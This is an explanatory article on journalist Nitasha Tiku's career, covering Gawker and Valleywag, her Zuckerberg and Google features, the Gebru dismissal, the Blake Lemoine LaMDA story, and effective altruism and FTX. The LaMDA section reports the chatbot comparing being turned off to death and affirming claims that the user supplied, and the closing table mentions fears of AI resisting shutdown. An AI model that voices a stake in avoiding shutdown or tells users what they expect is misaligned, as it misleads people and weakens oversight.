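# Nitasha Tiku's career in technology journalism, from Valleywag to the Washington Post

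## From New York blogs to Wired: Tiku's career before the Washington Post

Nitasha Tiku is an American journalist who has covered Silicon Valley for several blogs, websites and magazines and, from 2019 until a round of layoffs in February 2026, for the Washington Post. Many people outside the industry know Tiku for breaking the news of a Google engineer who believed that the company's AI had become conscious, the story Niki Christoff cited when introducing Tiku on the podcast Tech'ed Up. In The Nation's *Chatbots Are Repeating Social Media’s Harms* (2025), Tiku and the podcaster Paris Marx discussed how AI companies keep people using their products. Tiku covered the technology industry's people, money and beliefs before turning to AI, and brought questions about who builds these systems and who bears the consequences to a general newspaper.

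Tiku studied English and comparative literature at Columbia University and took a master's degree in journalism at New York University, according to *Tiku among the Washington Post layoffs* (Roush, 2026). Roush lists Tiku's early employers as the entrepreneurs' magazine Inc., the website of New York magazine, and the weekly newspaper the New York Observer. At New York, she contributed to the news blog Daily Intelligencer. She then spent almost two years at Betabeat, the Observer's technology blog, before becoming a senior writer at Gawker, the New York gossip and news site.

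John Cook, Gawker's editor, told staff in a memo that Tiku's deep knowledge of the tech beat and her many sources on it would help the site "deflate egos and mock stupidity and expose fraud", according to Adweek's *Gawker Adds Senior Writer*.

### The OneTaste feature

In October 2013 Gawker published "My Life With the Thrill-Clit Cult", Tiku's long first-person feature about OneTaste, a San Francisco company. OneTaste taught "orgasmic meditation", a practice of genital stroking between partners. Longform, a website that collected long magazine articles, summarized the piece as an investigation of a company that promised personal and professional success through the practice.

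Tiku got the lead from a venture capitalist, an ordinary source on the technology beat. In a passage that Longreads reprinted, she recalls having breakfast that March with the investor, who had just moved to New York from San Francisco. The investor had not tried OM, but had a friend at OneTaste who would do it when nervous before a big meeting. Tiku met the friend, Joanna Van Vleck, in June. Van Vleck, who was OneTaste's president by the time the piece ran, said that staff did not practice "right in the office", but that when two employees had a disagreement, the company's answer was "OM together". Tiku wrote that this seemed transgressive "even for hippie-hedonist San Francisco".

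The piece on OneTaste was as much about work as sex. The company sold intimacy as a way to get ahead, and one of its executives described it as a tool for managing staff. Tiku learned this by following a piece of gossip to someone inside the company and interviewing them.

Later reporting was much darker. BloombergQuint's *The Dark Side of the Orgasmic Meditation Company* said that a decade of press coverage had barely got past the "titillating veneer" of the practice, and that reporters had used the word "cult" as a joke. Gawker's headline is open to that criticism. People who spoke to BloombergQuint used the word seriously, and one of them, Michal, described psychological manipulation and said "I lost my understanding of money." Nicole Daedone, OneTaste's founder, played along with the joke. Isaacs (2025) recounted that in 2015, the year the company launched a $36,000 course, Daedone took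 off a blazer in front of a cheering audience to show a top printed with the word CULT. In June 2025 a jury convicted Daedone and the company's former sales chief of forced labor conspiracy. Van Vleck's remark about employee disputes, which passed in 2013 as a curiosity of San Francisco office life, reads very differently after that verdict.

### Valleywag

Gawker Media owned Valleywag, a gossip and criticism site about Silicon Valley. It started in February 2006 with a post revealing that Larry Page, one of Google's founders, had dated Marissa Mayer, then a senior employee. The justification was that reporters on the beat already knew and had kept quiet to stay on good terms with Google. Gawker Media closed the site in 2011 and revived it in April 2013 under the editor Sam Biddle.

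Valleywag filled a gap in coverage of Silicon Valley by publishing what insiders knew or guessed and other outlets would not print. The Benton Institute's *In Silicon Valley, Gossip, Anger and Revenge* described an industry whose executives expected obedience from reporters, gave out information grudgingly and sometimes bought part of a publication. Fred Turner, who chaired Stanford's communication department, said Americans knew the Valley mainly through its advertising, self-promotion and products. The Benton Institute also called Valleywag abrasive, cynical and "sometimes unfair".

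Valleywag's unfairness was sometimes simple error. Years before Tiku arrived, its editor Owen Thomas wrongly reported, based on gossip from an unidentified source, that a drunk employee had caused a major power failure at a data center. In 2008 Hacker News, a discussion site run by the start-up investor Y Combinator, banned links to Valleywag. Y Combinator's founder, Paul Graham, said that the title was the most interesting thing in nearly all of Valleywag's articles.

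Biddle's version had its own critics. In *A blogger takes aim at Silicon Valley*, Roush (2013) relayed a New York Times account of Biddle's feud with Sarah Lacy, founder of the technology blog PandoDaily. Biddle accused Lacy of doing the industry's bidding and called her a "free-market monster" after she criticized a strike by transit workers. Lacy replied that Valleywag had not uncovered the stories it blamed other reporters for missing, and said, "Not calling people before you write about them is not noble." Lacy and others asked how Biddle could report accurately on Silicon Valley from New York.

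Tiku, who became Biddle's co-editor, moved to San Francisco in 2014. Some of her Valleywag work did not fit the site's reputation. That June she published a long Q&A with the Harvard law professor Larry Lessig about billionaires, politics and Uber, under a headline about why readers should have faith in Silicon Valley.

In late October 2014 Biddle became a senior writer at Gawker and Tiku took over his duties (Mullin, 2014). She told Business Insider that Valleywag was well placed to keep driving debate about diversity, "brogrammers" (macho male programmers) and the Valley's "awkward transition from the underdog to power central". Within a month she had left for The Verge, as Business Insider reported on November 20 in *Valleywag Lead Editor Nitasha Tiku Joins The Verge* (2014).

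Joel Johnson, Gawker Media's editorial director, said the site would "putter along" through the holidays until a replacement started in January. Asked whether Valleywag would live on, he answered, "Yes, for better or for worse!" It lasted about another year, until Gawker Media shut it for good in November 2015 while cutting back its smaller sites, Fortune (2015) reported. Gawker Media declared bankruptcy the following June, after a series of lawsuits that Poynter (2016) said the Silicon Valley billionaire Peter Thiel had orchestrated.

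### The Verge and BuzzFeed News

The Verge, a technology and culture site, hired Tiku to work in San Francisco alongside the reporter Casey Newton. Business Insider gave Tiku's new title as senior editor, but Adweek's *Nitasha Tiku Jumps to The Verge* gave it as senior writer. Nilay Patel, The Verge's editor-in-chief, wanted to improve the site's coverage of Silicon Valley and thought its platform, with 31 million visitors a month, would amplify Tiku's "already-powerful voice". He was also trying to turn The Verge from a trade publication into something closer to GQ or Wired. Tiku's stated reason for joining was that The Verge had been the fastest to see how far the Valley's products and culture had spread into ordinary life.

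That job lasted about six months. In May 2015 BuzzFeed hired Tiku for its San Francisco bureau, then under the journalist Mat Honan. Her explanation, reprinted from Business Insider in *BuzzFeed hires Tiku to cover tech news* (Roush, 2015), is the clearest early statement of what she thought the beat was for. She said covering the industry's rise and its effect on society was "the most engrossing reporting opportunity" of her years on the subject. She saw curiosity, confusion and anxiety about Silicon Valley among people who had never heard of Techmeme, a website insiders use to follow technology news. Honan had been writing for those people for years, and Tiku wanted to as well.

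In August 2016, BuzzFeed published Tiku's feature on the beauty start-up Glossier and the reinvention of its founder, Emily Weiss, from reality-television villain to guru of natural-looking skin. The following April, Tiku wrote about the changing image of Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive. BuzzFeed News titled the article *Mark Zuckerberg’s Makeover Is a Political Campaign Without the Politics*, while Longform calls it *Selling Mark Zuckerberg* (2017).

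Zuckerberg had resolved to spend 2017 visiting all 50 states and talking to people about their lives. A photographer who had worked for Barack Obama and a communications employee who collected names and quotes came along. After each trip, Zuckerberg posted an account to his 88 million Facebook followers. He had also published a 6,000-word letter about building a "global community". Many people took this as the start of a presidential run and laughed off his denials.

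Tiku thought they had misread it. She argued that the head of a company with 1.8 billion users needs goodwill to smooth the way for its products and ideas, much as a candidate needs votes to push policies through, and that Zuckerberg could use campaign methods to win that goodwill without running for office. He had reasons to want it in 2017. Facebook was facing criticism over misinformation in the 2016 election, and talk of antitrust regulation was growing. Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, had also pledged 99 percent of their Facebook shares, worth an estimated $45 billion, to the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic company that aimed to change public policy on education and science.

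Facebook turned down repeated requests for an interview with Zuckerberg, so Tiku relied on other people and on documents. She spoke to his friends and mentors, including LinkedIn's founder, Reid Hoffman, as well as publicists, the technology journalist Kara Swisher and the industry critic Maciej Cegłowski. Bill Gates answered by email, and a former Facebook executive and a former Obama aide spoke anonymously. In emails from 2010, released through public records requests, the Facebook vice president Elliot Schrage planned the announcement of a $100 million gift to schools in Newark and advised colleagues to "avoid hot-button words if we can". In another email, published by WikiLeaks, Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, asked Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman to advise Zuckerberg on building political operations.

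Tiku based much of her argument on a close reading of what Zuckerberg had published. After a lunch with military spouses at Fort Bragg, he wrote that they kept in touch with deployed relatives through Facebook, Messenger, WhatsApp and Skype. Tiku pointed out that his company owned three of the four. She read the long letter the same way and found that section after section opened with the future of society but amounted to a forthcoming Facebook feature. The tour, she wrote, looked less like a presidential bid and "more like a focus group".

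The article discusses AI only briefly. In 2016 Zuckerberg had built a digital butler called Jarvis for his home and released polished videos in which Jarvis, voiced by the actor Morgan Freeman, made toast and taught Zuckerberg's daughter Mandarin. Tiku saw the videos as advertising meant to make people feel that AI was useful, personal and safe to have at home, and to associate it with Facebook.

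Tiku's account of a deliberate effort to make Zuckerberg more likable, beginning in late 2015, comes from one unnamed source. She supported it with a report in The Information, a technology news site, that Facebook had begun tracking whether people thought the company "cares about users". Schrage's emails are good evidence of how carefully Facebook chose its words, but they were seven years old and concerned a different event. Tiku inferred that the tour served the company, and the people closest to Zuckerberg rejected the cynical version of that view. Hoffman told her that the new openness was "substantive", and other mentors attributed it to maturity and fatherhood. Brooke Hammerling, a publicist, thought it was calculated but saw nothing wrong with that. Zuckerberg did not run for president in 2020, which is consistent with both Tiku's reading and Hoffman's.

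Lacy's old complaint that Valleywag did not call people first does not apply to this article. Tiku keeps some of the site's mockery, as when she writes that Zuckerberg's associates seemed "allergic" to admitting he had had any help, but she also gives them room to answer.

### Wired and the move to the Post

By March 2018 Tiku was a senior writer at Wired. That month she told the Longform podcast that journalism suited her because she had always been "incredibly nosy", which she immediately corrected to "curious", and the job "gives you a license to ask any question". With a willing editor, she said, a reporter could pursue something fascinating. She also described a drawback: "I don't have the machismo, 'breaking news' sort of a thing." Instead, she felt able to "try on different hats" wherever she worked.

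The show notes to Longform's *Episode 286* (2018) reflect this range. The OneTaste feature comes up at 4:25 and the next listed topic at 15:50, so a story then more than four years old may have taken up a quarter of the conversation. The notes also list a story about the documents that WeWork, the shared-office company, had used to convince investors it was worth billions. Obtaining such documents is breaking news by most definitions, so the remark about machismo is better read as describing temperament than output.

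Roush also lists stories from these years on the fashion for intermittent fasting among male tech workers, the undemocratic side of tech philanthropy, and a church trying to market religion to software engineers. Tiku repeatedly wrote about what people in the industry believed and how their money let them act on those beliefs. In August 2019 Wired published her cover story on turmoil inside Google, and later that year she joined the Washington Post as its tech culture reporter. Roush described the job as covering both the people who shape Silicon Valley's culture and those affected by the "wealth, power and practices of tech titans."

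Four terms became central to that beat as AI took up more of it. A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write and converse. AI ethics is research and advocacy on the present harms of AI, such as bias, surveillance and the unpaid use of people's work. AI safety is work to keep advanced AI from causing severe harm, up to human extinction. One part of it, alignment, aims to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, and some of its wealthiest supporters have put large sums into AI safety.

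## Reporting on Google: employee revolt, Timnit Gebru and Blake Lemoine

### Three years of conflict

Before joining the Post, Tiku wrote the 2019 Wired cover story *Three Years of Misery Inside Google, the Happiest Company in Tech*. She interviewed 47 current and former Google employees for it, according to KQED's *Tensions Between Google Management and Employees Exposed*. She also questioned executives. The article, more than 11,000 words long, followed the company from the aftermath of the 2016 election to the summer of 2019.

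Tiku traced the trouble to habits that Google's leaders had deliberately encouraged. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive, had co-written a 2014 book urging companies to get rid of "knaves", who lie or loaf, but to protect "divas", brilliant people whom colleagues find difficult. Schmidt told Wired that Google needed "these aberrant geniuses" because they usually produced the best products. Casey Newton, in *Google’s internal activism is spreading across tech companies*, summarized Tiku's argument that Google nurtured a culture of dissent until the arguments became public, and then began to become less open.

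One of those arguments concerned James Damore, an engineer who wrote a memo claiming that women were on average biologically less suited to the work. In a passage reprinted in Boing Boing's *Deep look at the Googler Uprising, drawing on insider interviews* (2019), Tiku described the executives' meeting about Damore. She cited the news site Recode's report that half of those present opposed firing him. Two senior women then asked their colleagues how they would react to the same arguments about race. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, fired Damore but told staff that employees with minority views felt under threat and must be free to dissent. Right-wing commentators still attacked the company.

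Other employees protested against Google's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage with AI, and on a censored search engine for China. In November 2018, 20,000 people in 50 cities walked out over the news that Google had paid Andy Rubin, the creator of its Android software, about $90 million to leave after he was accused of sexual misconduct. Business Insider connected the payment to Schmidt's remark about aberrant geniuses, since a company that tolerates bad behavior from its most valued employees has trouble disciplining them.

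Google's openness made all this worse because staff of all political views could read and argue on the same internal forums, and people on both sides leaked what they found there. In the notes to its podcast on the story, *How Google’s Secrecy Lead to Company Turmoil*, Wired also blamed executives for hiding controversial projects and disagreeing about how to handle political disputes. Management responded by giving staff less access. The founders stopped appearing at TGIF, the company-wide meeting. Live questions ended, and employees could watch recordings for a week instead of years. Google said dropping live questions was fairer to people in other time zones.

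*Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019) had covered the walkout for Fortune three months before Tiku's article. Tiku added to that coverage by connecting disputes that readers had encountered separately. Her 47 interviews are a large number for a magazine article, but people who talk to reporters are not a random sample of a workforce. In December, Fortune (2019) noted that the extent of the rebellion was hard to measure.

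In Marketplace's *Wired gets the tea on three years of struggle at Google* (2019), Tiku called the conflict "the new normal" and said executives had told her they would not close the internal forums. She thought closing them would cause too great a backlash and expected executives to look for subtler ways to influence discussion. Within months, Google had fired four employees, saying they had broken its rules on access to sensitive data, and had hired a firm that advises employers on combating union organizing. In December 2020, Tiku wrote in the Post that Google had fired outspoken workers and shut down forums.

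### Timnit Gebru and the paper on language models

Tiku wrote that line in an article about Timnit Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In September 2020 Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written about the ethics of large language models. Bender had not, so they began a paper with Mitchell, three other Google employees and a graduate student. They called it "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" ("stochastic" means involving chance) and argued that these models string together probable words much as a parrot repeats speech, without understanding it.

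The paper reviewed earlier findings, without new experiments, on the energy that training consumes and on collections of web text too large to check for racist or sexist language. It also warned that people would attribute intentions to a program that wrote fluently. Some readers called the paper one-sided. Bender told Tech Brew (2021) that the authors had wanted to put the risks in one place because so much other work looked only at the benefits.

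In late November Megan Kacholia, a Google executive, told Gebru to retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names. Kacholia gave Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a list of objections that he could read aloud to Gebru but not send. Gebru wrote a six-page reply. On December 1 she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and made future reviews more transparent. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave once she had time to limit the disruption to her team. She also emailed an internal list for women in AI research, telling colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity "because it doesn't make a difference".

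Kacholia replied the next night that Gebru's employment would end sooner than Gebru had proposed, and criticized the email to the list as unfit for a manager. Google says it accepted a resignation, while Gebru says she was fired. She had offered to leave at a later date, and only if Google refused her conditions. Because Google ended her employment before then, "fired" is the more accurate word. The Post used it from the start, in a report that Google News credits to Drew Harwell and Tiku.

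Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, defended the decision in a memo to staff. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed the memo alongside Gebru's message. Dean wrote that reviewers had received the paper a day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks, and that the authors had submitted it without waiting for a response. He also said the paper ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru's message described sending the paper to more than 30 researchers and alerting the public relations and policy staff before writing it. Both accounts could be true, since circulating a draft differs from passing a formal review.

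Tiku's *Google hired Timnit Gebru to be an outspoken critic of unethical AI*, published on December 23, added emails and personnel documents from inside Google. The company had promoted Gebru two months earlier, after a high score on her annual appraisal. Dean's only suggestion in his review for increasing her impact was to help make a new language tool "consistent with our AI Principles". Gebru replied that her team was already writing about the risks of such models. On October 20 Dean asked for a draft and said he "would definitely learn from reading it". Six weeks later Google dismissed her. Gebru told Tiku that she could not "imagine anybody else who would be safer than me".

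These documents make poor performance an unlikely explanation, and they show that the paper's subject could not have surprised Dean. They do not address his complaint about the deadline or show who objected to the paper. Tiku nevertheless concluded that Google was resisting scrutiny it claimed to welcome. She cited researchers at the company who said that papers promoting the benefits of language models got through review more easily. Google declined to comment, beyond pointing out that 200 people outside Gebru's team also worked on responsible AI.

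Tom Simonite's later reconstruction for Wired, *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (2021), included the same exchange with Dean but was more cautious about motive. Simonite could not establish who had decided to suppress the paper, or why. Some employees pointed to the commercial importance of language models for search and advertising. Others suspected a turf war with teams closer to Google's products. Google said managers had withheld details of their feedback because they feared Gebru would spread it around the company. One researcher anonymously told Simonite that Gebru's behavior was "very far outside the norm".

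Gebru's position may never have been as safe as the appraisal suggested. She told MIT Technology Review (2020) that when she was due to become a manager, Bengio had to relay a question from others at Google about whether she knew she could be fired.

Simonite's reporting also weakened Dean's case against the paper. The complaint about missing research on energy efficiency concerned only one of eight sections, and academics usually fix missing citations by revising. The conference accepted the paper.

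Mitchell was convinced that discrimination had played a part in Gebru's dismissal, so she wrote a script to search her work email for notes she had kept on alleged incidents. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her in February, saying she had taken confidential documents. Her lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. That spring, Google announced that large language models would become more important to its search engine and voice assistant.

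### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

One of those models was LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications, Google's internal system for building chatbots. Tiku made it widely known with her article *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*, published on June 11, 2022.

The engineer was Blake Lemoine, who had worked at Google for seven years, mostly on search, before moving to its Responsible AI organization. In the fall of 2021 he began chatting with LaMDA to test whether it would produce discriminatory or hateful language. When he brought up religion, he noticed replies about the program's own rights and personhood, and he pressed further. Lemoine was an ordained mystic Christian priest. He told Tiku that he had concluded in his capacity as a priest, not a scientist, that LaMDA was a person, and had then tried to prove it by experiment.

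An exchange about Isaac Asimov's third law of robotics had particularly impressed Lemoine. The law requires a robot to protect itself unless doing so would harm a human or break an order, and Lemoine thought it amounted to building slaves. LaMDA replied with a question about how a butler differs from a slave. When Lemoine answered that a butler gets paid, LaMDA replied that an AI did not need money. He took this as evidence that the program knew what it needed.

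In April 2022 Lemoine sent executives a document titled "Is LaMDA Sentient?" with extracts from his conversations with the program. In one, he asked about fear, and the program produced a passage comparing being turned off to death. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, and Jen Gennai, the head of Responsible Innovation, looked into Lemoine's claims and dismissed them. A spokesperson, Brian Gabriel, said Google had told Lemoine there was no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and "lots of evidence against it".

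Lemoine had also invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and talked to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered Google's unethical activities. Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy. Before losing access to his account, he emailed a list of 200 people with the subject line "LaMDA is sentient", but nobody replied.

Lemoine invited Tiku to try LaMDA in early June. Her first attempt produced stilted answers like those Siri or Alexa might give. When she asked whether LaMDA ever thought of itself as a person, it said no and described itself as "an AI-powered dialog agent". Lemoine said the program had told Tiku what she wanted to hear, because she had never treated it like a person.

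Tiku tried again, following Lemoine's guidance on phrasing, and this time the conversation flowed. Lemoine had praised LaMDA's ideas for solving famous problems in physics and computer science, but when Tiku asked it for bold ideas about climate change, it suggested taking public transportation, eating less meat, buying food in bulk and using reusable bags, and linked to two websites.

The change makes sense for a program that predicts what comes next. It is more likely to produce a personal reply when the user writes to it as a person than as a piece of software. In a clearer example that Vice quoted from the transcript, Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if that was true. The answer began "Absolutely," but Lemoine had supplied the claim himself. His explanation for Tiku's failed attempt undermines his case, because if LaMDA's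 answers follow the user's expectations, its claims to be a person are no more reliable than its denials.

For the same reason, the denial does not prove that LaMDA was not conscious. A system could write movingly about death without experiencing anything, or be conscious and still give unreliable reports about itself. Tiku also did not run a controlled test, which would have meant asking the question about personhood many times and changing only the framing. She did not print Lemoine's guidance, and the only exchange she described from the fluent session was about climate change.

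The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh agreed that the claim about LaMDA was nonsense, but his reason was that nobody has a satisfactory definition of consciousness. The blog post *Sentience on Stilts* called this "a rather strange philosophy" and brought up the Magic 8 Ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions. We can know that a toy has no inner life without first defining consciousness. It is less clear how far this applies to a language model, because its replies depend on what the user writes and the toy's do not.

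Most of the experts Tiku quoted were sceptical. Bender told her that people had not "learned how to stop imagining a mind" behind machine-made text, and objected to terms such as "learning" because they falsely liken the models to the human brain. Mitchell read a shortened version of Lemoine's document and saw a computer program. She worried about how such a convincing illusion would affect the public, though she spoke warmly of Lemoine, whom she used to introduce to new colleagues as "Google's conscience". Tiku herself wrote that the models relied on pattern recognition, "not wit, candor or intent".

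Researchers were harsher after the story was published. Kahn (2022) wrote in Fortune that if they could agree on one thing, it was that Lemoine was wrong. In *Nonsense on Stilts*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2022) called everything LaMDA produced "bullshit" and saw no reason to wonder whether anything people knew how to build in 2022 was sentient. Popular Science's *Unpacking Google’s ‘sentient’ AI controversy* highlighted his comparison with foreign Scrabble players who use English words to score points without knowing what they mean. The writer Max Read observed that none of the other researchers in Tiku's article shared "even a fraction" of Lemoine's anxiety.

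Gebru and Mitchell responded in the Post on June 17. According to AlterNet's *These former Google researchers warned about the limits of artificial intelligence* (2022), they said they were not surprised because their disputed paper had predicted that people would see a mind in a language model. They argued that calling a product sentient shifts responsibility for its harms from the company to an imaginary independent being. They also thought the excitement distracted from present problems such as biased training data and exploited workers. Gebru later made the same objection to the AI safety movement. She and Mitchell urged the media to hold power to account instead of falling for "the bedazzlement of seemingly magical AI systems".

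Some of the coverage made Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient look more credible than it was. Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022) described "a debate raging in Silicon Valley" over whether AI could come alive. The Newcomer podcast credited Tiku with having "got the world wondering" whether people would soon have meaningful conversations with AI. Tiku's framing contributed to this. Her article opens with Lemoine at his laptop and describes a growing "chorus of technologists" who thought consciousness might be near. Apart from Lemoine, the only member of that chorus she named was Agüera y Arcas, who had rejected Lemoine's claim but had written in the Economist that he "felt the ground shift" while using LaMDA.

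However, Tiku reported that rejection near the top of the article, and her own sessions with the chatbot gave readers a practical reason to doubt what they had read. Lemoine published his transcript on Medium that weekend, so the claim would have become public without the Post. Tiku's article is weaker as evidence that experts were divided, but it holds up well as an account of how a man paid to test a chatbot came to believe it was sentient, years before chatbots led some ordinary users into harmful beliefs.

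Google had fired Lemoine by July 31, when Prater (2022) reported that Lemoine was not concerned about convincing the public. According to a later caption to Prater's article, many other people have since come to believe chatbots are conscious, and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has warned about this.

### The weapons pledge

On February 4, 2025, Tiku and De Vynck reported in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* that Google had removed from its AI principles a list of four applications it would not pursue. The list covered weapons, surveillance, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and uses that violated international law and human rights. The employees in the Wired story had won this commitment through their protests against Project Maven in 2018, after which Google let the contract lapse and published the principles. Tiku and De Vynck found the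 list on a copy of the page archived the previous Thursday. Quartz credited the Post with spotting the change first.

The old pledge was narrower than the headline suggests. As quoted by Quartz, it ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" and technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people. Google could still take other defense work. In the new principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for international law but named no applications it would refuse.

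Google would not answer specific questions about weapons and surveillance. It referred the reporters to a blog post in which two executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments protect national security. Hassabis had said in 2015 that when Google bought his company, DeepMind, the terms barred any military or surveillance use of its technology.

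Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who had worked on emerging technologies for the Pentagon, thought it made sense for Google to update its policy as AI became more important to the military. OpenAI was already working with the weapons maker Anduril, and Anthropic with the defense contractor Palantir. Lilly Irani, a professor and former Google employee, said the original principles had also promised to respect international law and human rights, and spoke of "the emptiness of Google’s promises". The Post had recently reported, based on internal documents, that Google gave Israel's military greater access to its AI tools after the Hamas attack of October 2023, while the pledge was still in force.

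## Reporting on effective altruism and the AI safety movement

Five months after the LaMDA story, Tiku wrote about effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members had worried about advanced AI for years. The movement was in the news because of Sam Bankman-Fried, one of its largest donors and the founder of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. He had allegedly used customers' money to cover the debts of his trading firm, Alameda Research.

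### The FTX article

Six days after the filing, Tiku (2022) argued in *The do-gooder movement that shielded Sam Bankman-Fried from scrutiny* that EA had made Bankman-Fried look more trustworthy than he was. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of EA's founders, had met him when he was a student interested in protesting against factory farming. MacAskill encouraged him to take a high-paying job in finance and donate the money, which EA calls "earning to give". By 2022 Bankman-Fried was a billionaire who drove a Toyota Corolla and planned to give his fortune away. Tiku wrote that his closeness to self-sacrificing people "often helped deflect the kind of scrutiny" that someone who got rich quickly in an unregulated offshore industry might otherwise face.

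She also argued that the movement's priorities had changed. Its early supporters gave heavily to mosquito nets to prevent malaria. Later, many turned to the danger of a hostile AI. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had developed that idea, and technology billionaires such as Elon Musk helped spread it.

Part of the reasoning behind this change is longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Suppose that a trillion people could live in the future if humanity survives. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save a million lives on average, and a longtermist can compare that with the lives that mosquito nets would save for the same money. Both numbers are guesses, which weakens the argument. Tiku described Bostrom's version as a vision of space colonies and "digital people", in which an existential risk is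 anything that stands in the way. Her description leaves out the simplest reason to prevent extinction, which doesn't depend on any view about digital people. Extinction would also kill about eight billion living people, so the same one-in-a-million reduction would save 8,000 of them on average.

Tiku examined the movement's funding through Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It had given $728.8 million to global health and development, $255.8 million to reducing risks from advanced AI, and $234 million to growing the EA community. Tiku contrasted the last two sums with the $4.9 million given for South Asian air quality.

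That contrast is unfair because it sets whole fields against one narrow cause. Global health received almost three times as much as AI risk, and more than AI risk and EA growth together. Tiku printed the global health figure, so an attentive reader could correct for this. A bigger problem is that only annual figures, not multi-year totals, can show money moving from one cause to another. Bankman-Fried's giving is better evidence of the change, since he had pledged his billions specifically to existential risks.

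The headline makes a stronger claim than the article supports. To show that EA shielded Bankman-Fried, Tiku needed to find people who would have looked harder at him if not for EA. Her best example is an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organization. The host, Rob Wiblin, laughed off the idea that Bankman-Fried's pledge was insincere and asked whether any expensive things tempted him. Bankman-Fried, who lived in an oceanfront penthouse in the Bahamas, replied that he kind of liked nice apartments. Tiku also quoted his message to Vox, after the collapse, that being ethical is "what reputations are made of, to some extent". This supports her argument, though by then he was disgraced and denying that he had ever been a true adherent.

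Much of the remaining evidence shows only association. Alameda's first employees and early funding came from EA. Bankman-Fried gave $27 million to a political committee backing candidates who cared about pandemics, a favorite longtermist cause. EA groups gave students free books. EA's leaders had a motive to protect him, but these facts do not show that anyone did. Tiku said that media portrayals invariably mentioned the Corolla, but she did not name a reporter, regulator or investor who had gone easy on FTX because of it.

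Stronger evidence soon appeared. The day after Tiku's article, Semafor published *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018*. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* followed in March 2023, based on documents and interviews with seven people. In April 2018, four Alameda executives had confronted Bankman-Fried with a document accusing him of "gross negligence" and of misreporting numbers. He refused to resign, so they left, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees. At least three people warned MacAskill about him in 2018 and 2019. Colleagues also warned Holden Karnofsky, later co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, and Nick Beckstead, who later ran Bankman-Fried's charitable FTX Future Fund.

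MacAskill continued to support Bankman-Fried. When Musk was buying Twitter in 2022, MacAskill offered to introduce Bankman-Fried as a possible partner. Musk asked, "You vouch for him?" and MacAskill answered, "Very much so!" An early Alameda employee told TIME that Bankman-Fried's standing in EA, which this friendship strengthened, discouraged people who hoped to work for EA organizations from speaking out. Tiku's article did not make this connection. In less than nine months, the Future Fund gave more than $160 million to EA causes, including about $33 million to organizations connected with MacAskill.

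However, the warnings were about dishonesty and poor management, and none of the people who gave them foresaw the fraud. Another early employee pointed out in *Some Comments on the Recent FTX TIME Article* that those who left Alameda before FTX existed could not have known first-hand of improper dealings between the two. EA's leaders seem to have lent their reputation to a man they had reason to distrust, which is a serious failing but different from covering up a known crime.

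On November 2, 2023, a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts (New Statesman, 2023). He received a 25-year sentence. The judge put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders, according to *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026). The appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026, the same week that Bankman-Fried applied for a presidential pardon, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (ABC News, 2026).

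The verdict confirms that there was fraud at FTX, but it does not explain why so few people looked for it. Neumeister also mentions a Super Bowl advertisement and celebrity supporters such as the quarterback Tom Brady. EA was one of several things that made FTX look respectable, and the headline overstates its role.

Some critics of EA made broader claims than Tiku had. Truthdig's *The Grift Brothers* repeated her Open Philanthropy figures to show that EA still had plenty of money, and said the movement had "always lacked integrity, honesty and common-sense." Tiku's reporting does not support so broad a judgment of a community she put at roughly 7,000 people.

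### The guide to AI's rival factions

In late March 2023, Musk and many AI researchers signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. Yudkowsky thought a pause was too weak and wanted a worldwide shutdown. In a guide for the Post, Tiku explained who these people were and why they disagreed. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* (2023) is a reprint of that guide and has no byline.

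Tiku described four groups and, for each, its argument, the people behind it and its influence.

| Group | What its members think, in Tiku's account | People or organizations she names |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | AI must follow its programmers' intentions and must not seek power or resist being turned off | Open Philanthropy, the FTX Future Fund, some staff at leading labs |
| AGI believers | Artificial general intelligence, as capable as a human, could help humanity flourish | OpenAI, DeepMind |
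| AI doomers | A sufficiently powerful AI will wipe out human life | Yudkowsky and his Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| AI ethicists | Bias, synthetic media and AI that sounds human are already causing problems, and talk of an apocalypse helps companies market their products | Timnit Gebru, Abeba Birhane, Deborah Raji |

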